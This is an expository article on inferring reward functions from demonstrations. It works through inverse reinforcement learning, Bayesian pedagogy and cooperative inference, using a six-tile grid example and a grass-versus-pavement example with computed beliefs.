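# Adaptive demonstration as evidence about preferences: teachers who adjust what they show to the learner

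## Inferring preferences from demonstrations

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods by which a machine learns a task by watching someone else do it. The machine is called the learner, and the demonstrator, usually a person, is called the teacher. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides these methods into two groups. In one, the learner copies the teacher's behaviour. In the other, it infers the objective behind that behaviour and plans its own actions to achieve it, which lets it act sensibly in situations where it never saw the teacher act.

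The objective is usually a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how much the teacher wants it. Reward functions are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, which involves trading off following distance, speed, lane position, distance from pedestrians and more. They say that they drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application they know of, which fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16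 to 24 per cent.

In adaptive demonstration, a teacher who knows that a learner is watching adjusts the performance to how the learner will interpret it. Standard methods for inferring preferences don't account for this possibility. To understand what adapting could change, we first need to understand how those methods interpret an ordinary performance.

### A grid with two colours

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for where each action leads, and a reward function. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) studied teaching with a grid of coloured tiles. An invented board of six tiles is enough to illustrate the basic ideas.

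| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | white | purple | white |
| Bottom row | start | orange | goal |

The state is the tile on which the teacher stands, and an action is a move to a neighbouring tile (up, down, left or right). Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives +10 and ends the task. White tiles don't change the reward. Each of the two colours is either safe, and doesn't change the reward either, or penalised, and gives a further −4 when the teacher steps on it. The learner knows these rules but not which colours are penalised, so it has four candidate reward functions.

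A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the teacher can expect from there on,

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. On this board γ is 1, so the value is a plain total. An optimal policy earns the highest value from every state. The quantity Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

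Two routes matter most. The short one goes right, through orange, and reaches the goal in two moves. The long one goes up, across purple and down to the goal in four moves.

| Candidate reward function | Total for the short path | Total for the long path |
|---|---|---|
| Both colours safe | 8 | 6 |
| Only orange safe | 8 | 2 |
| Only purple safe | 4 | 6 |
| Both colours costly | 4 | 2 |

### One path, several explanations

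Suppose the teacher takes the short path. This path is optimal under three of the four candidates, including the one where neither colour is safe, because the teacher has to cross one of them and crossing orange is quicker. A learner that assumes the teacher is optimal can therefore rule out "only purple safe" but has no grounds for choosing among the other three. A second demonstration from the same tile would not help, since an optimal teacher would take the same path.

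The learner's task on the board is easier because there are only four candidates. If the reward function can be anything, a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal, a problem that Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) calls degeneracy. The set even includes a function that assigns zero reward everywhere, since it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell use a heuristic that picks a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives a single reward function, but it isn't guaranteed to be the teacher's.

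Some of the ambiguity is harmless. If we add a bonus of 3 for stepping onto purple and a penalty of 3 for leaving it, every path that ends at the goal keeps its old total, so teachers would behave the same way and learners would make the same plans. This is an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero where the task ends. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data. They prove that if a teacher errs in a known way, of the kind the next part describes, the teacher's behaviour determines the reward function up to potential shaping and changes that leave every action's expected immediate reward the same. An optimal teacher's behaviour leaves more ambiguity,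 including the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward doesn't change which choices are best.

The doubt about purple is more troublesome. It doesn't matter on this board, where a competent teacher never needs to step on purple, but it would matter on a board with purple in the middle of the short route. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that demonstrations of the same reward function in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can remove ambiguity that would remain however long the learner watched in one environment. It is then useful for the learner to identify which differences between the remaining candidates would change what it does next.

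### Updating on a noisy teacher

Real teachers make mistakes, and a learner that insists on perfect behaviour may find that no sensible reward function fits. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner keep a probability for each candidate instead of settling on one. For this it needs a likelihood, that is, a rule for how probable each action is under each reward function. They use the Boltzmann model, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value:

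P(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/T),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s, and Q comes from the candidate reward function R. The temperature T sets the amount of error. Near zero, the teacher almost always picks the best action. When T is very high the choice is close to random. The scale of the rewards and the temperature can stand in for one another (doubling both changes nothing), so a learner that does not know the temperature cannot recover the scale either.

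Economists reached the same formula from different assumptions. In the models of choice that Rawat and Rust survey, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random because the observer does not see everything that influences those choices. Under these models, a driver who takes a slower street may have a reason that is missing from the data.

Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a new probability for each candidate:

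P(R | s, a) = P(a | s, R) P(R) / Σ P(a | s, R′) P(R′),

with the sum over all candidates R′. Let the learner on the six-tile board begin with 0.25 on each of the four, let T be 1, and let the teacher's first move be to the right, onto orange. The only alternative at the start tile was to go up.

| Candidate | Q of right | Q of up | Probability of right | Belief after first move | Belief after reaching the goal |
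|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 8 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Only orange safe | 8 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Only purple safe | 4 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Both costly | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

(When only orange is safe, the best move after going up is to turn round and come back, so that Q is 6 even though the path across purple earns 2.) For the first row, we divide 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.22 by the sum of the four such products, 0.69, to get 0.32. The learner has almost ruled out "only purple safe" and has raised the probabilities of the other three by the same amount.

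The second move, from orange into the goal, is perhaps surprisingly slight evidence that both colours carry a penalty rather than that both are safe. A teacher on the orange tile could also have stepped up onto purple or back to the start. If both colours are safe, these mistakes lose little reward, so the Boltzmann model makes them fairly common and gives the straight move a probability of 0.79. If both carry a penalty, the mistakes lose much more reward, and the straight move has a probability above 0.99. By the end of the path, the probability that purple carries a penalty has risen from 0.50 to 0.67, although the teacher may have had no reason to go there.

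More demonstrations help if the teacher really does err at temperature 1. Such a teacher occasionally strays onto purple, and does so more often when purple is safe, so the learner can use these errors to infer whether it is safe. If the teacher never errs, more demonstrations make the learner's inference worse. After ten repetitions of the short path, the learner would consider "both costly" about ten times as probable as "both safe", whichever is true.

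Ramachandran and Amir assume that the teacher is trying to maximise total reward, and that the teacher's policy does not change over time or in response to earlier actions and observations. The second assumption allows the learner to multiply the probabilities of separate moves, as in the table.

### Rewards as weighted features

A board with thousands of tiles has too many possible reward functions to list. Most methods therefore describe each state by its features and assume the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of feature values and w is the list of weights. The learner then has to infer only the weights. In Abbeel and Ng's driving example, the features might record whether the car has just hit another car or is in the middle lane.

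Adding up the features along a path gives its feature counts. On the six-tile board, the useful features are moves made, orange tiles entered, purple tiles entered and arrivals at the goal. The short path has counts of (2, 1, 0, 1) and the long one has (4, 0, 1, 1). If both colours carry a penalty, the weights are (−1, −4, −4, 10). Multiplying each count by its weight and adding the results gives the totals of 4 and 2 from the earlier table.

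Matching the teacher's feature counts means finding a policy whose average counts equal the teacher's. Such a policy earns the same average reward as the teacher whatever the reward weights are, because the weights multiply the same counts. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm relies on this. It finds the weights under which the teacher outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is small. Some mixture of these policies then has average counts within ε of the teacher's, and for weights of bounded size, its average reward is also within ε of the teacher's. Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm need not recover the true reward function.

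That is enough for a learner that will work where the teacher worked, but it can fail elsewhere. For example, the learner from the last table might face a second board, where the short route crosses purple and an all-white route takes two more moves. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner unsure of the reward function maximizes its expected reward by planning with the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by its beliefs. Under that average, a step onto purple has a penalty of about 2.7 (4 × 0.67), which is more than the 2 lost by taking the longer route, so the learner takes the white route. If purple is safe, the learner loses 2 unnecessarily. This loss, from acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one, is called regret.

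Matching the teacher's average feature counts also doesn't determine which behaviour to choose, because many different mixtures of behaviour can produce the same averages. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced maximum-entropy IRL, which considers every probability distribution over paths that matches the teacher's counts and picks the one that adds no further preference among paths. When actions have deterministic outcomes, a path with feature counts f has probability proportional to exp(w · f), so equally good paths are equally likely and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

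### A teacher who acts as if alone

These methods differ in how much error they allow. Ng and Russell assume optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng assume the expert is trying to maximise the reward, "without necessarily succeeding". Ramachandran and Amir, like Ziebart and colleagues, assume the expert can choose badly but rarely chooses very badly. In all four, the teacher's behaviour does not depend on what the learner believes or will conclude. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use the term "demonstration-by-expert" for this assumption that the teacher acts well, or nearly so, as though no learner existed.

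The assumption is quite reasonable for some data. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to the GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh in twelve weeks. Those drivers presumably chose their streets to get passengers to their destinations, not to instruct an algorithm. But someone who demonstrates a task to a learner is trying to teach it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert behaviour is not in general the best way to do that.

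On the six-tile board, a teacher for whom both colours are safe, and who knows that the learner is unsure about purple, might instead go from orange up onto purple and reach the goal from there, which takes two extra moves. Under the Boltzmann model that step up is a mistake, and at temperature 1 the model predicts that a teacher with this reward function will make it about 11 per cent of the time.

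## What makes a demonstration adaptive

Two teachers might make that detour across purple for different reasons. One might make it by mistake, while the other would have gone straight to the goal if the learner had already known that purple is safe. Because their paths are identical, the definition of adaptive demonstration has to refer to how the teacher chose the path.

### A test for adaptivity

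A teacher is an adaptive demonstrator if its behaviour would change when the learner's beliefs or way of learning changed but the task and reward function stayed the same. A teacher that would behave the same way with any learner is a fixed demonstrator. "Behaviour" here means the probabilities of the teacher's choices, since a noisy teacher's choices vary between runs for reasons unrelated to the learner.

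To put this in symbols, let ξ be a whole demonstration, M the task, R the reward function and L the learner model, which is the teacher's assumptions about what the learner believes and how it updates. The teacher is adaptive if

P(ξ | M, R, L) ≠ P(ξ | M, R, L′)

for at least one pair of learner models L and L′. The condition refers to the learner model because a teacher can only respond to changes in the learner that the teacher notices or hears about.

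The demonstration ξ includes the situation in which it starts, so an adaptive teacher doesn't have to act suboptimally. Instead of making a detour, the teacher could choose a board with purple in the middle of the short route and take that route. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) study such a teacher, which always follows an optimal policy but chooses where to start and which of several optimal paths to take. They compare it to a driving instructor who sees that a student can't reverse into a parking space and picks the next exercise accordingly.

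### What the teacher wants and what the teacher knows

A teacher may care about the task reward, the accuracy of the learner's inference, or both. Separately, the teacher may know nothing about the learner, have a general model of how learners think, or observe this particular learner's progress.

| | Knows nothing about the learner | Has a general model | Observes this learner |
|---|---|---|---|
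| Wants task reward only | literal expert | acts like the literal expert | acts like the literal expert |
| Wants learner's accuracy only | has no basis for choosing | open-loop teacher | closed-loop teacher |
| Wants both | acts like the literal expert | open-loop teacher who limits the cost | closed-loop teacher who limits the cost |

Standard IRL methods assume that the teacher is a literal expert. To adapt a demonstration, a teacher needs some interest in what the learner infers and some idea of how it infers. A teacher who only wants the task reward has no reason to use what they know about the learner, and one who knows nothing about the learner has little basis for adjusting the demonstration, even if they want to help.

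The experiments by Ho and colleagues show how a teacher's aim can vary. In one, demonstrators earned a bonus only for how well a partner did after watching them. In the other, they also kept the points they won during the demonstration, so a long detour across penalised tiles would have cost them money. A teacher can also care about both their own results and the learner's without a separate reward for teaching. In an assistance game, the human and the machine both receive the human's reward, which only the human knows. The human teaches because the machine will later earn more for both of them if it has understood. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that teaching is not itself an objective in this game.

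A closed-loop teacher revises its choice of demonstrations after observing the learner, whereas an open-loop teacher chooses them from a learner model alone. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) gives an example in which a delivery robot teaches a person. The robot's penalty for crossing mud is three times its penalty for a move. It first takes a two-move detour around some mud, from which the person can infer that the mud penalty is at least twice the move penalty. The person might then expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour, so the robot drives through the mud on a second map, where a detour would take four moves. The robot could have planned both demonstrations in advance. The teaching becomes closed-loop when the robot asks the person to predict its path on a new map and gives a further demonstration if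 the prediction is wrong.

Lee and colleagues added the test because, in their earlier work, a preselected series of demonstrations improved people's understanding of the later concepts but worsened their understanding of the early ones, perhaps because the series moved on too quickly. Human teachers can also benefit from information about what the learner understands. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a person who is teaching a robot to assemble a chair, finds out that the robot is unsure how to turn the chair leg, and concentrates on that.

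If the learner updates predictably and the teacher knows the rule, the teacher can calculate what the learner believes after each demonstration without observing the learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies in an assistance game needs to depend only on the current state and the machine's beliefs. A human who knew the machine's policy could track those beliefs by watching the same moves the machine sees. Observing the learner is valuable when the teacher's model of it might be wrong. Kamalaruban and colleagues also consider a teacher who has no model of how the learner updates, only a noisy estimate of its current policy.

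### Informative without being adaptive

A demonstration can reveal a lot about the reward without being meant to. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward function. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same unless they cared enough about speed, in which case they went off the road to overtake the car in front. Going off the road is worse driving, but it distinguishes the drivers who want speed from the others.

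Chan and colleagues measured the learner's accuracy by log loss, the average of −log P(true reward | behaviour), where lower is better. It was 1.383 for drivers with a horizon of seven steps, 0.824 for five and 0.690 for three. This means the learner typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 0.25, 0.44 and 0.50, respectively. With four candidates, 0.25 is no better than guessing. All these drivers are fixed demonstrators, because their behaviour depends only on the reward function and the environment.

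The explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π).

Here H(R) is the learner's uncertainty about the reward function before it knows the teacher's policy π, and H(R | π) is its uncertainty afterwards. A bias increases the mutual information if it makes teachers with different reward functions behave more differently. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks the learner can infer nothing about the reward from optimal behaviour but can identify it exactly from some biased policy. They prove the same for the Boltzmann model in tasks with one state and two actions. In these tasks the same action is best under every candidate reward function, but the learner can tell how much better it is from the teacher's error rate. This result concerns the whole policy, and the learner would have to watch many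 choices to estimate how often the teacher picks each action.

The effect also appeared outside driving. In twenty small random environments, Chan and colleagues tested simulated teachers with eight departures from rationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and random error. For seven of the eight, some strength of the bias made long demonstrations more informative than a rational teacher's, though many other strengths made them less informative. The learner also needs to know about the bias. When it wrongly treated biased teachers as Boltzmann teachers, it could do worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations.

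Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate. Someone who followed this training the same way with every learner would still be a fixed demonstrator, even though the trainer had a learner in mind. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, give a similar example in which a person teaches a robot to sort screws by pointing out a short one. Some people point to any short screw, while others pick one close to the cutoff between short and long, which gives the robot more information. Losey and O'Malley assume that the robot's behaviour doesn't affect a person's strategy, so someone who picked near the cutoff out of habit would still be a fixed demonstrator, even though their choice was informative.

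Open-loop teachers are hard to identify from recorded behaviour because, as long as their learner model stays the same, the task and the reward function also determine their behaviour. An experimenter would have to tell them something different about the learner and see whether their behaviour changed. Ho and colleagues compared people doing a task with people demonstrating it. The comparison shows that people respond to having a learner, but not whether they would respond to a change in what the learner believes.

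### Other reasons why demonstrations change

In active learning, the learner chooses what to ask. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) uses the example of finding a threshold between 0 and 1, where numbers on either side have different labels. A learner that chooses which numbers to ask about can halve the remaining interval each time, so it needs about ten questions to locate the threshold to within a thousandth. A teacher who knows the threshold can do it with two examples, one just below it and one just above. A person who truthfully answers an active learner's questions is a fixed demonstrator, because the same question would get the same answer whatever the learner believed. A learner with different beliefs would ask different questions and so get different answers, but the test should count the question as part of the task and hold it constant.

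Behaviour can also change because the teacher is still learning the task. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) imagine Alice learning a board game by playing against her grandfather while Bob, who doesn't share a language with them, watches. Alice's play would improve in the same way whatever Bob believed. She counts as a fixed demonstrator here because her behaviour doesn't depend on the learner, Bob, even though it changes over time.

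When a teacher is still improving, her early mistakes are useful to the learner because they show what to avoid. Jacq and colleagues consider a teacher who improves by shifting towards actions that had higher value under her previous policy. They prove that a learner can recover her reward function, up to potential shaping, from two successive policies if it knows both policies exactly and how the environment works. They also tested an approximate method on four simulated robots, scaling scores so that the teacher's first observed policy scored 0 and her last scored 1. After training on the reward function it had inferred, the learner scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three of the robots. On the fourth, a hopping robot, it scored −0.99. Jacq and colleagues suspect that because the robot often fell over early in the teacher's training, the learner inferred that falling was rewarding.

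How much an observer can infer about the preferences of someone who is still learning them depends on how that person learns. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a film service whose user is still finding out which films they like. If we assume only that the user's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the service can do well by copying the user's latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much the user prefers one film to another. The service can recover this if the user's choices settle into the Boltzmann model, because how often the user chooses each film then reflects how strongly they prefer it.

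Suppose a user of such a service watches comedies in January and thrillers in June. She may have discovered that she prefers thrillers, in which case June is better evidence of what she would have enjoyed all along. Her taste may have changed, in which case January is good evidence of what she wanted then but not of what she wants now. Or she may like both, and be choosing thrillers to tell the service something new because she thinks it already knows about the comedies. She is an adaptive demonstrator only in this last case. A change of taste is a change in the reward function, which the test holds constant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the human's reward function stays the same throughout an assistance game.

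### Hard cases

Ho and colleagues describe a cook who makes sure that an observer sees her wash her hands after touching raw chicken. She would wash them anyway, for hygiene, but the display is adaptive if she would skip it for a colleague who already knew about raw chicken. If she washes just as conspicuously for everyone, or when alone, the display is just a habit. A learner that didn't separate the display from the washing might conclude that washing slowly and in full view is part of the recipe.

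An expert using a saw may slow down so that a novice can follow, or because an inexperienced person standing nearby could get hurt. In the second case, the task has changed to include keeping the novice safe. To apply the test properly, we would replace the novice with someone equally clumsy who is not trying to learn. If the expert works just as slowly, the slowness is a safety precaution and not a response to the novice's learning.

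Someone who records a lesson alone, for an audience that may never exist, still passes the test, because they would explain different things to imagined beginners than to imagined experts. This is open-loop teaching, since no actual viewer can affect the recording. Someone who is showing off or trying to mislead an audience also passes if what they do depends on what they think the audience believes. The table above doesn't cover their aims, because it includes only teachers who want the learner to be right or don't care.

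A teacher with a false model of the learner is adaptive too, but may teach worse than a fixed demonstrator. In another example from Losey and O'Malley, a robot reaches for a plate and wants a person to realise that it isn't going for the cup. Some people learn most from an exaggerated movement and others from a direct one. A robot that assumes everyone needs exaggeration will teach the second group worse than one that reaches directly for the plate. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) therefore separates the learner's actual ability from the teacher's estimate of it. Closed-loop teaching can bring the two closer together. In Losey and O'Malley's simulations, a robot started with the wrong assumptions but observed the person's beliefs after each movement, and after about five steps it taught as well as a fully informed robot. Those simulated people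 revealed their beliefs completely, which real learners rarely do.

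## A teacher who chooses demonstrations by what the learner will infer

A teacher with a learner model can predict what the learner would conclude from each possible demonstration, but still needs a rule for choosing among them. One such rule comes from psychology, where Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, studied people who teach a concept by giving examples. They assume that the teacher knows the correct hypothesis h and picks data d with probability

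P(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α,

where P_learner(h | d) is the probability that the learner will give the correct hypothesis after seeing d. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the teacher works out the right-hand side for every available d and divides by the total. This approach is known as Bayesian pedagogy.

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful data. Ho and colleagues give the example of teaching "even numbers" with three numbers. Someone drawing even numbers at random is as likely to produce 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202, but the first set would probably make a learner think the concept is "the number 2". Suppose these are the only two sets available, and the learner would give "even numbers" a probability of 0.2 after the first and 0.8 after the second. If α is 0, the teacher picks each set half the time, as random drawing would. If α is 1, the teacher picks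 them 20 and 80 per cent of the time, in proportion to those probabilities. If α is 2, the figures are about 6 and 94 per cent, and as α goes to infinity, the probability of picking the second set approaches 1.

Shafto and colleagues argue that always picking the best set is a fragile policy, because the teacher may be wrong about the learner's prior beliefs or way of updating, and may therefore misjudge which set is best. They set α to 1 throughout their paper.

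The learner may also know that a teacher chose the data. In a game that Shafto and colleagues devised, a teacher conveys a hidden rectangle by marking points inside or outside it. If the learner expects two inside points to lie in opposite corners, it will infer the smallest rectangle that contains both, and the teacher then does best to mark opposite corners. The 18 students who played the teacher mostly did this, with 87 per cent of their inside points in the corners after an adjustment for area. Each player's best choice depends on the other's, so a calculation needs a starting point. A natural one is a literal learner, which doesn't know that anyone is teaching it.

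### Doing, observing and showing

Ho and colleagues apply the rule to demonstrations. The data are now a whole path ξ, and the hypothesis is a reward function R. Their model has three layers:

P_doing(ξ | R) = the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the moves in ξ

P_observing(R | ξ) ∝ P_doing(ξ | R) P(R)

P_showing(ξ | R) ∝ P_observing(R | ξ)^α

The first layer is a fixed demonstrator who is only doing the task. The second is a literal learner who reasons about that demonstrator, and the third is a pedagogic teacher who reasons about what the learner will infer.

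The six-tile board is small enough to run the whole algorithm on. The algorithm first computes the value of every action under each of the four candidate reward functions, which gives four Boltzmann policies. It then lists the paths the teacher may consider, which are the seven that reach the goal in at most four moves. For each path, it multiplies the move probabilities under each policy, which fills a table of four candidates by seven paths. Bayes' rule turns each path's four numbers into the literal learner's beliefs. Finally, the algorithm takes one candidate, raises the learner's belief in it after each path to the power α, and divides by the sum over paths. The results below are for a teacher for whom both colours are safe, with the temperature at 1.

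| Tiles entered | Fixed demonstrator | Literal learner's belief in "both safe" | Pedagogic teacher, α = 1 | Pedagogic teacher, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange, goal | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| orange, start, orange, goal | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| orange, purple, orange, goal | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| orange, purple, white, goal | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| white, purple, orange, goal | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
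| white, start, orange, goal | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| white, purple, white, goal | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

(The fixed demonstrator's column adds up to 0.92 because it sometimes takes longer paths.)

The detour from the earlier sections, over orange and purple and then down to the goal, raises the learner's belief in "both safe" to 0.74. Stepping up onto purple and back onto orange takes the same number of moves and raises it to 0.97. After the detour, the learner still gives "only purple safe" a probability of 0.20, since the teacher might have stepped on orange by mistake and then left it. A teacher who returns to orange is very unlikely to be penalized there, so that probability falls below 0.01.

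The teacher doesn't always have to take extra steps to make the goal clearer. Suppose two equally short paths lead to a goal. A teacher who is only trying to reach it is equally likely to take either, while one heading for a different goal would be more likely to take the second. Ho and colleagues prove that a pedagogic teacher then prefers the first path, even though both end at the goal and so reveal it anyway.

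### Why the list of paths has to be limited

The last step of the algorithm fails without a limit on the paths, because the teacher could step back and forth between orange and purple any number of times. A second round trip raises the literal learner's belief in "both safe" above 0.999, and further trips bring it closer to 1. Infinitely many paths would then produce a belief close to 1, so the beliefs would sum to infinity and the teacher couldn't assign the paths probabilities. A fixed demonstrator doesn't have this problem, because each extra round trip makes a path less probable under the Boltzmann model.

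Ho and colleagues therefore set a maximum path length and drop any path whose probability is below a threshold under all the Boltzmann policies. When they fitted the model to people's behaviour, the maximum was between 7 and 11 moves and the threshold between one in a hundred thousand and one in ten billion. These settings affect the predictions. With a limit of two moves, the teacher on the six-tile board could take only the short path, and with a limit of six, the teacher would favour the double round trip.

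### The price of teaching

The short path earns the teacher 8 and the step onto purple and back earns 6, but the formula for showing doesn't include this difference, because the teacher's only aim there is to shape the learner's belief. Penalties still have an indirect effect. A path that would be very bad under the true reward function is improbable under it, so a literal learner will usually take that path as evidence for some other reward function. This doesn't restrain the teacher much when the penalty is the same under every candidate, as with the −1 for each move. The extra moves make the path less probable under all four candidates, and Bayes' rule depends only on how those probabilities compare.

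In a second version of the model, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, make the teacher pay for what it does. For each move the teacher receives

R(s, a, s′) + κ(b′ − b),

where b and b′ are the literal learner's belief in the true reward function before and after the move. The number κ (kappa) says how much task reward a rise in belief is worth to the teacher. If κ is 0, the teacher is a fixed demonstrator.

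When the discount factor is 1, the rises and falls in belief add up to the final belief minus the initial one. A teacher on the six-tile board who steps onto purple and back gives up 2 points of reward to raise the learner's final belief from 0.28 to 0.97. This is worth doing if κ × 0.69 is more than 2, or κ is above about 2.9. A second round trip loses another 2 points but adds only 0.028 to the belief, so it is worth doing only if κ is above about 71. The lost reward therefore limits looping, which the first version can limit only by restricting the list of paths.

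The added term resembles potential shaping, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged. But a potential must be zero where the task ends, whereas the learner keeps its belief after the demonstration is over, so the teacher can gain from changing that belief.

This kind of teacher plans over pairs of a tile and a belief. Standing on orange with a doubtful learner is a different situation from standing on orange with a convinced one, so the best move can differ, and repeated visits to a tile need no special treatment. The method also works when moves have random outcomes and the teacher can't simply pick a path. Beliefs vary continuously, which makes the planning computationally difficult, so the 2018 paper approximates them with a finite grid of values.

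The two versions also measure success differently. Raising a belief b to the power α is the same as taking exp(α log b), so the first teacher responds to ratios of beliefs and the second to differences. The first teacher values a path that leaves the learner's belief at 0.01 instead of 0.001 as much of an improvement as one that leaves it at 1 instead of 0.1, while the second considers the former improvement a hundredth as large. We expect the two teachers to disagree most about learners who start out nearly certain of something false.

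We can also add a penalty for selecting each demonstration to the first version. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) defines the teacher's total penalty as −log P_learner(h | d) plus a term for selecting d. At α = 1, adding a penalty of one unit per move to the example in the table above raises the probability of the short path from 9 to 41 per cent.

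### Walking on the grass

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use an even smaller example, which lets us follow the reasoning beyond the first teacher. A learner knows that walking on the pavement is always allowed and wants to know whether walking on the grass is allowed too. It watches someone walk to a destination that both routes reach equally well.

If grass is allowed, a literal walker, who is a fixed demonstrator, uses grass or pavement equally often. If grass is forbidden, the walker uses only the pavement. Let the learner start with a probability of 1/2 for each case. A literal learner who sees the walker on the grass knows that it is allowed. One who sees the walker on the pavement gives "allowed" a probability of

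(1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3.

When grass is allowed, a learner who sees the teacher take the grass will believe with probability 1 that it is allowed, and one who sees the teacher take the pavement will believe so with probability 1/3. A pedagogic teacher with α = 1 therefore takes the grass with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4. When grass is forbidden, the teacher always takes the pavement. A pragmatic learner who knows this and sees the teacher take the pavement believes that grass is allowed with probability (1/4)/(1/4 + 1) = 1/5. A teacher who expects that learner takes the grass with probability 5/6 when it is allowed, so the next learner's belief after seeing the pavement falls to 1/7.

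| Round of reasoning | Teacher's probability of grass, if allowed | Learner's belief in "allowed" after pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Literal walker, literal learner | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Pedagogic teacher, pragmatic learner | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| One round further | 5/6 | 1/7 |
| Two rounds further | 7/8 | 1/9 |

To find the rule behind the last column, let p be one learner's belief after pavement. The next teacher, when grass is allowed, takes the pavement with probability q = p/(1 + p). The learner who expects that teacher has the belief

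p′ = q/(1 + q) = p/(1 + 2p),

and turning both sides upside down gives

1/p′ = 1/p + 2.

The denominators therefore go up by 2 each time, and the belief tends slowly to 0. It takes 50 learners, counting the literal one, to bring it below 1 per cent.

A larger α speeds this up. The same steps give 1/p′ = 1/p^α + 2, so with α = 2 the beliefs are 1/3, 1/11 and 1/123. As α goes to infinity, the first pedagogic teacher always takes the grass when it is allowed, as in Milli and Dragan's version of the example. The first pragmatic learner then treats the teacher's choice of the pavement as proof that grass is forbidden.

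The walk on the pavement is the same in every row, but the significance of the teacher not taking the grass changes. That significance depends entirely on the learner's assumption that a teacher who could have shown the grass probably would have. If the walker is in fact literal, 1/3 is the correct belief and all the later ones are too low.

### Does the reasoning settle down?

*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) studies this back-and-forth in general. It defines cooperative inference as a pair of equations in which the teacher's choice of data depends on the learner's beliefs and the learner's beliefs depend on the teacher's choice. With α = 1 and equal priors, one can solve them using a table with a row for each demonstration and a column for each hypothesis. Dividing each row by its sum gives the learner's beliefs, and dividing each column by its sum gives the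 teacher's probabilities. Alternating these two steps until the numbers stop changing is called Sinkhorn scaling.

Yang and colleagues use an existing theorem to show that a square table converges if every hypothesis can be paired with a different demonstration that is possible under it. They also prove that communication becomes perfect in the limit exactly when only one such pairing exists. The grass example has only one, because grass can only go with "allowed", which leaves the pavement for "forbidden". Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, extend the convergence result to tables of any shape, provided that no row or column is all zeros. They note that convergence is slower when some positive entries have to shrink to zero, as happens in the grass example to the entry for taking the pavement when grass is allowed.

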